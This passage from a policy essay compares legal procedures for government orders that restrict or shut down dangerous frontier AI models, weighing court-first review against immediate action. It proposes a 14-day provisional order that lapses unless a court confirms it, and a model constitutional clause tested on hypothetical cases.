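| Who issues the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal court in Washington |
| The court's role | Reviews the order if the company petitions within 60 days | Decides whether to issue the order |
| The model in the meantime | Stays off while the Secretary reconsiders | Stays available until the court rules |
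| Length of the order | No end date | 45 days at first |

Requiring a court order before a restriction takes effect guards well against abuse. An official who wants to punish a company must first persuade an independent judge, and cannot punish it simply by keeping it restricted while a lawsuit drags on. The drawback is that a theft, an outbreak or the publication of a model's weights may happen before the judge rules.

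An agency can act within hours, but a company may lose customers and contracts before any review. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to respond, and the request counts as refused if no response comes. The company can go to the D.C. Circuit, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling, and that court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon. A company that defied an order for 200 days could face up to $4 billion in penalties, at $20 million a day. The bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights, so it can switch the model back on if a court later allows it.

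Cimino compares Anthropic's approach with existing law on urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake about frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants officials to "take it down first" and argue later, under a formal procedure that a company can quickly challenge.

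American safety law already contains both designs. Workplace inspectors must ask a judge to stop an imminent danger, but the judge can issue an order lasting up to five days before hearing from the employer. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the miners out at once, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. The workplace procedure shows that a court-first law can work quickly if a judge is always available and may rule before hearing from the company.

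The disagreement has also affected Senate negotiations. Negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Punchbowl News, as relayed by Newsquawk, reported that disputes with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate agreement on hold, and that the company objected to, among other things, an "ongoing injunction power" for the Commerce Department.

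Suppose a model has probability q of being dangerous. While a court decides, leaving a dangerous model available causes expected harm of h per day, and switching off a safe one costs c per day. Acting before the court rules is better if q × h is greater than (1 − q) × c. If h is $1 billion and c is $50 million (invented figures), it is better to act first whenever q is above about 5 per cent.

The length of the court case does not change that threshold, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison equally. But a mistaken or dishonest order costs $700 million if the case lasts 14 days and $10 billion if it lasts 200. An official acting in bad faith will also overstate q, so a drafter who wants speed should keep the first order very short.

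### A provisional order that lapses

Arrest without a warrant is a familiar example of a short power that a judge must soon confirm. Police may detain a suspect immediately, but under *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991) a judge must generally decide within 48 hours whether they had probable cause. A law on dangerous technologies could adapt this:

1. The agency issues a narrow order with written reasons, and applies to a court the same day to confirm it.
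2. The company sees the evidence, or as much as the court's procedures for secret material allow, and replies within a few days.
3. The order lapses on day 14 unless a judge finds a serious risk that milder measures would not contain.
4. A confirmed order lasts for a fixed period, and the agency needs current evidence to renew it.

This differs from Mowshowitz's proposal because the government has to go to court, as *Freedman v. Maryland* requires when a licence restricts speech. The order ends even if the company does nothing. A congressional override is also less necessary, because the order can end without Congress passing a law over a president's veto.

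The procedure needs a rule against repeating an order on the same evidence, or officials could renew a two-week ban forever. It also needs an exception for irreversible steps. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights on day 15 and the judge needs another week, the ban would expire before the ruling, and a later ruling could not undo the publication. The judge should be able to extend the order once, for a short period, after finding that the government has a serious case. For a danger that may never fade, annual renewal on current evidence makes more sense than Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal.

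Even a 14-day order can do damage. Officials could time it for a product launch or the end of an election campaign, and the threat of one might make a company obey. Judges may also confirm almost every order in the first two weeks, when they know least. Records of how often officials ask for orders and how often judges refuse them would help Congress see whether either problem was developing.

Requiring the government to compensate companies for mistaken orders would discourage careless ones. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no compensation, and the Constitution might not require any. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property. A duty to pay could also make officials hesitate when the danger is real. A sensible rule would compensate a company only if officials lacked reasonable grounds at the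 time, not merely because their fear later proved wrong. Mark and Scher add that a licensing law should state what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. That would settle whether a company with an approved model has a legal right to sell it, which the government could not take away without a hearing.

### A model constitutional clause

The following clause is an illustration of how a constitution could combine the power with its limits. No legislature has proposed it.

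> (1) The legislature may by law restrict a technology that creates a real risk of irreversible harm to very large numbers of people. (2) Every restriction must rest on evidence that a court can examine and must go no further than the danger requires. (3) Officials may act before a court does only if waiting could make the harm impossible to prevent. Their order lapses after fourteen days unless a court confirms it, and they may not repeat it on the same evidence. (4) A court may confirm an order for one year at a time. (5) No restriction may depend on anyone's opinions. (6) The state shall compensate people it restricts without reasonable grounds.

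The authority to legislate is permanent, while each order under it expires.

**A dangerous pathogen method.** Suppose officials learn on Friday that a biologist plans to post a method on Monday that would let a small laboratory make a pandemic virus. Nobody could withdraw the method once it was public, so the officials may act before a court does. A judge then has two weeks to hear from independent virologists. The clause works fairly well here, but the method will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, so the biologist could face one-year orders for life. If someone abroad publishes the same method, the order no longer prevents much and the court should end it. In the United States, the clause would also conflict with the Pentagon Papers test, because it is much easier to show a real risk than to show that harm will surely follow. The drafters would have to say which rule prevails.

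**A frontier model with a disputed flaw.** The export order against Anthropic's models is a good test of the clause. The government could argue that an attack on a hospital or power grid would be impossible to undo, though a judge might doubt that one narrow jailbreak threatened very large numbers of people. An order against foreigners of every nationality would probably go further than the danger required. Unless a court had confirmed it, the order of 12 June would have lapsed on 26 June, four days before the government lifted the last controls. The clause would have saved little time, but the government would have had to show a judge the jailbreak and answer Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same things. The clause sets no figure for a "real" risk, so two judges could look at the same tests and disagree.

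If officials try to silence a critic by shutting down a newspaper's chatbot that mocks the president, the clause should stop them, because they have no evidence of mass harm and the order plainly depends on an opinion. The clause fails when the critic's technology really is dangerous. If five companies sell equally risky models and officials stop only the one whose chief executive campaigns against the government, each part of the order may look justified, and the company would have to prove the motive. Anthropic could do so before Judge Lin partly because officials had put their anger in writing, which more careful officials would not do. A statute could help by making the agency explain why it had left similar products alone. The clause also does nothing about private threats that never become orders, and it protects nobody if the government controls the courts.

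Another gap is that the clause permits the legislature to act but never requires it to, so a government could ignore a danger without violating the clause. Adding a duty to protect would be easy, though the German cases suggest that judges would rarely use it to force a new restriction.

### Clause or statute

Most of the clause could go into an ordinary statute. Congress can already regulate a commercial technology under its power over trade, and it can include the 14-day limit, the yearly review and the compensation. A statute can also contain technical definitions that a constitution should leave out, and Congress can correct mistakes in a statute more easily.

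The main advantage of a constitutional clause is that its limits apply to every power the government has, while the safeguards in a statute usually cover only orders made under that statute. Cimino said Anthropic's draft "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If the draft had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department could still have sent the same letter. The Center for American Progress therefore wants safeguards to apply whichever authority officials use. Congress could pass such a rule by amending its export and emergency laws, but a later Congress could quietly exempt a new power from it.

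For the United States, that advantage is probably not worth the effort of an amendment yet. Nobody has tried a 14-day limit on a frontier model, and it would be unwise to put an untested number in a constitution that is so hard to amend. A statute that also covers the existing export powers would provide most of the benefit and show which limits work. A constitutional clause is more useful where the national parliament lacks a clear power to act, or where governments have repeatedly bypassed the limits in ordinary law.
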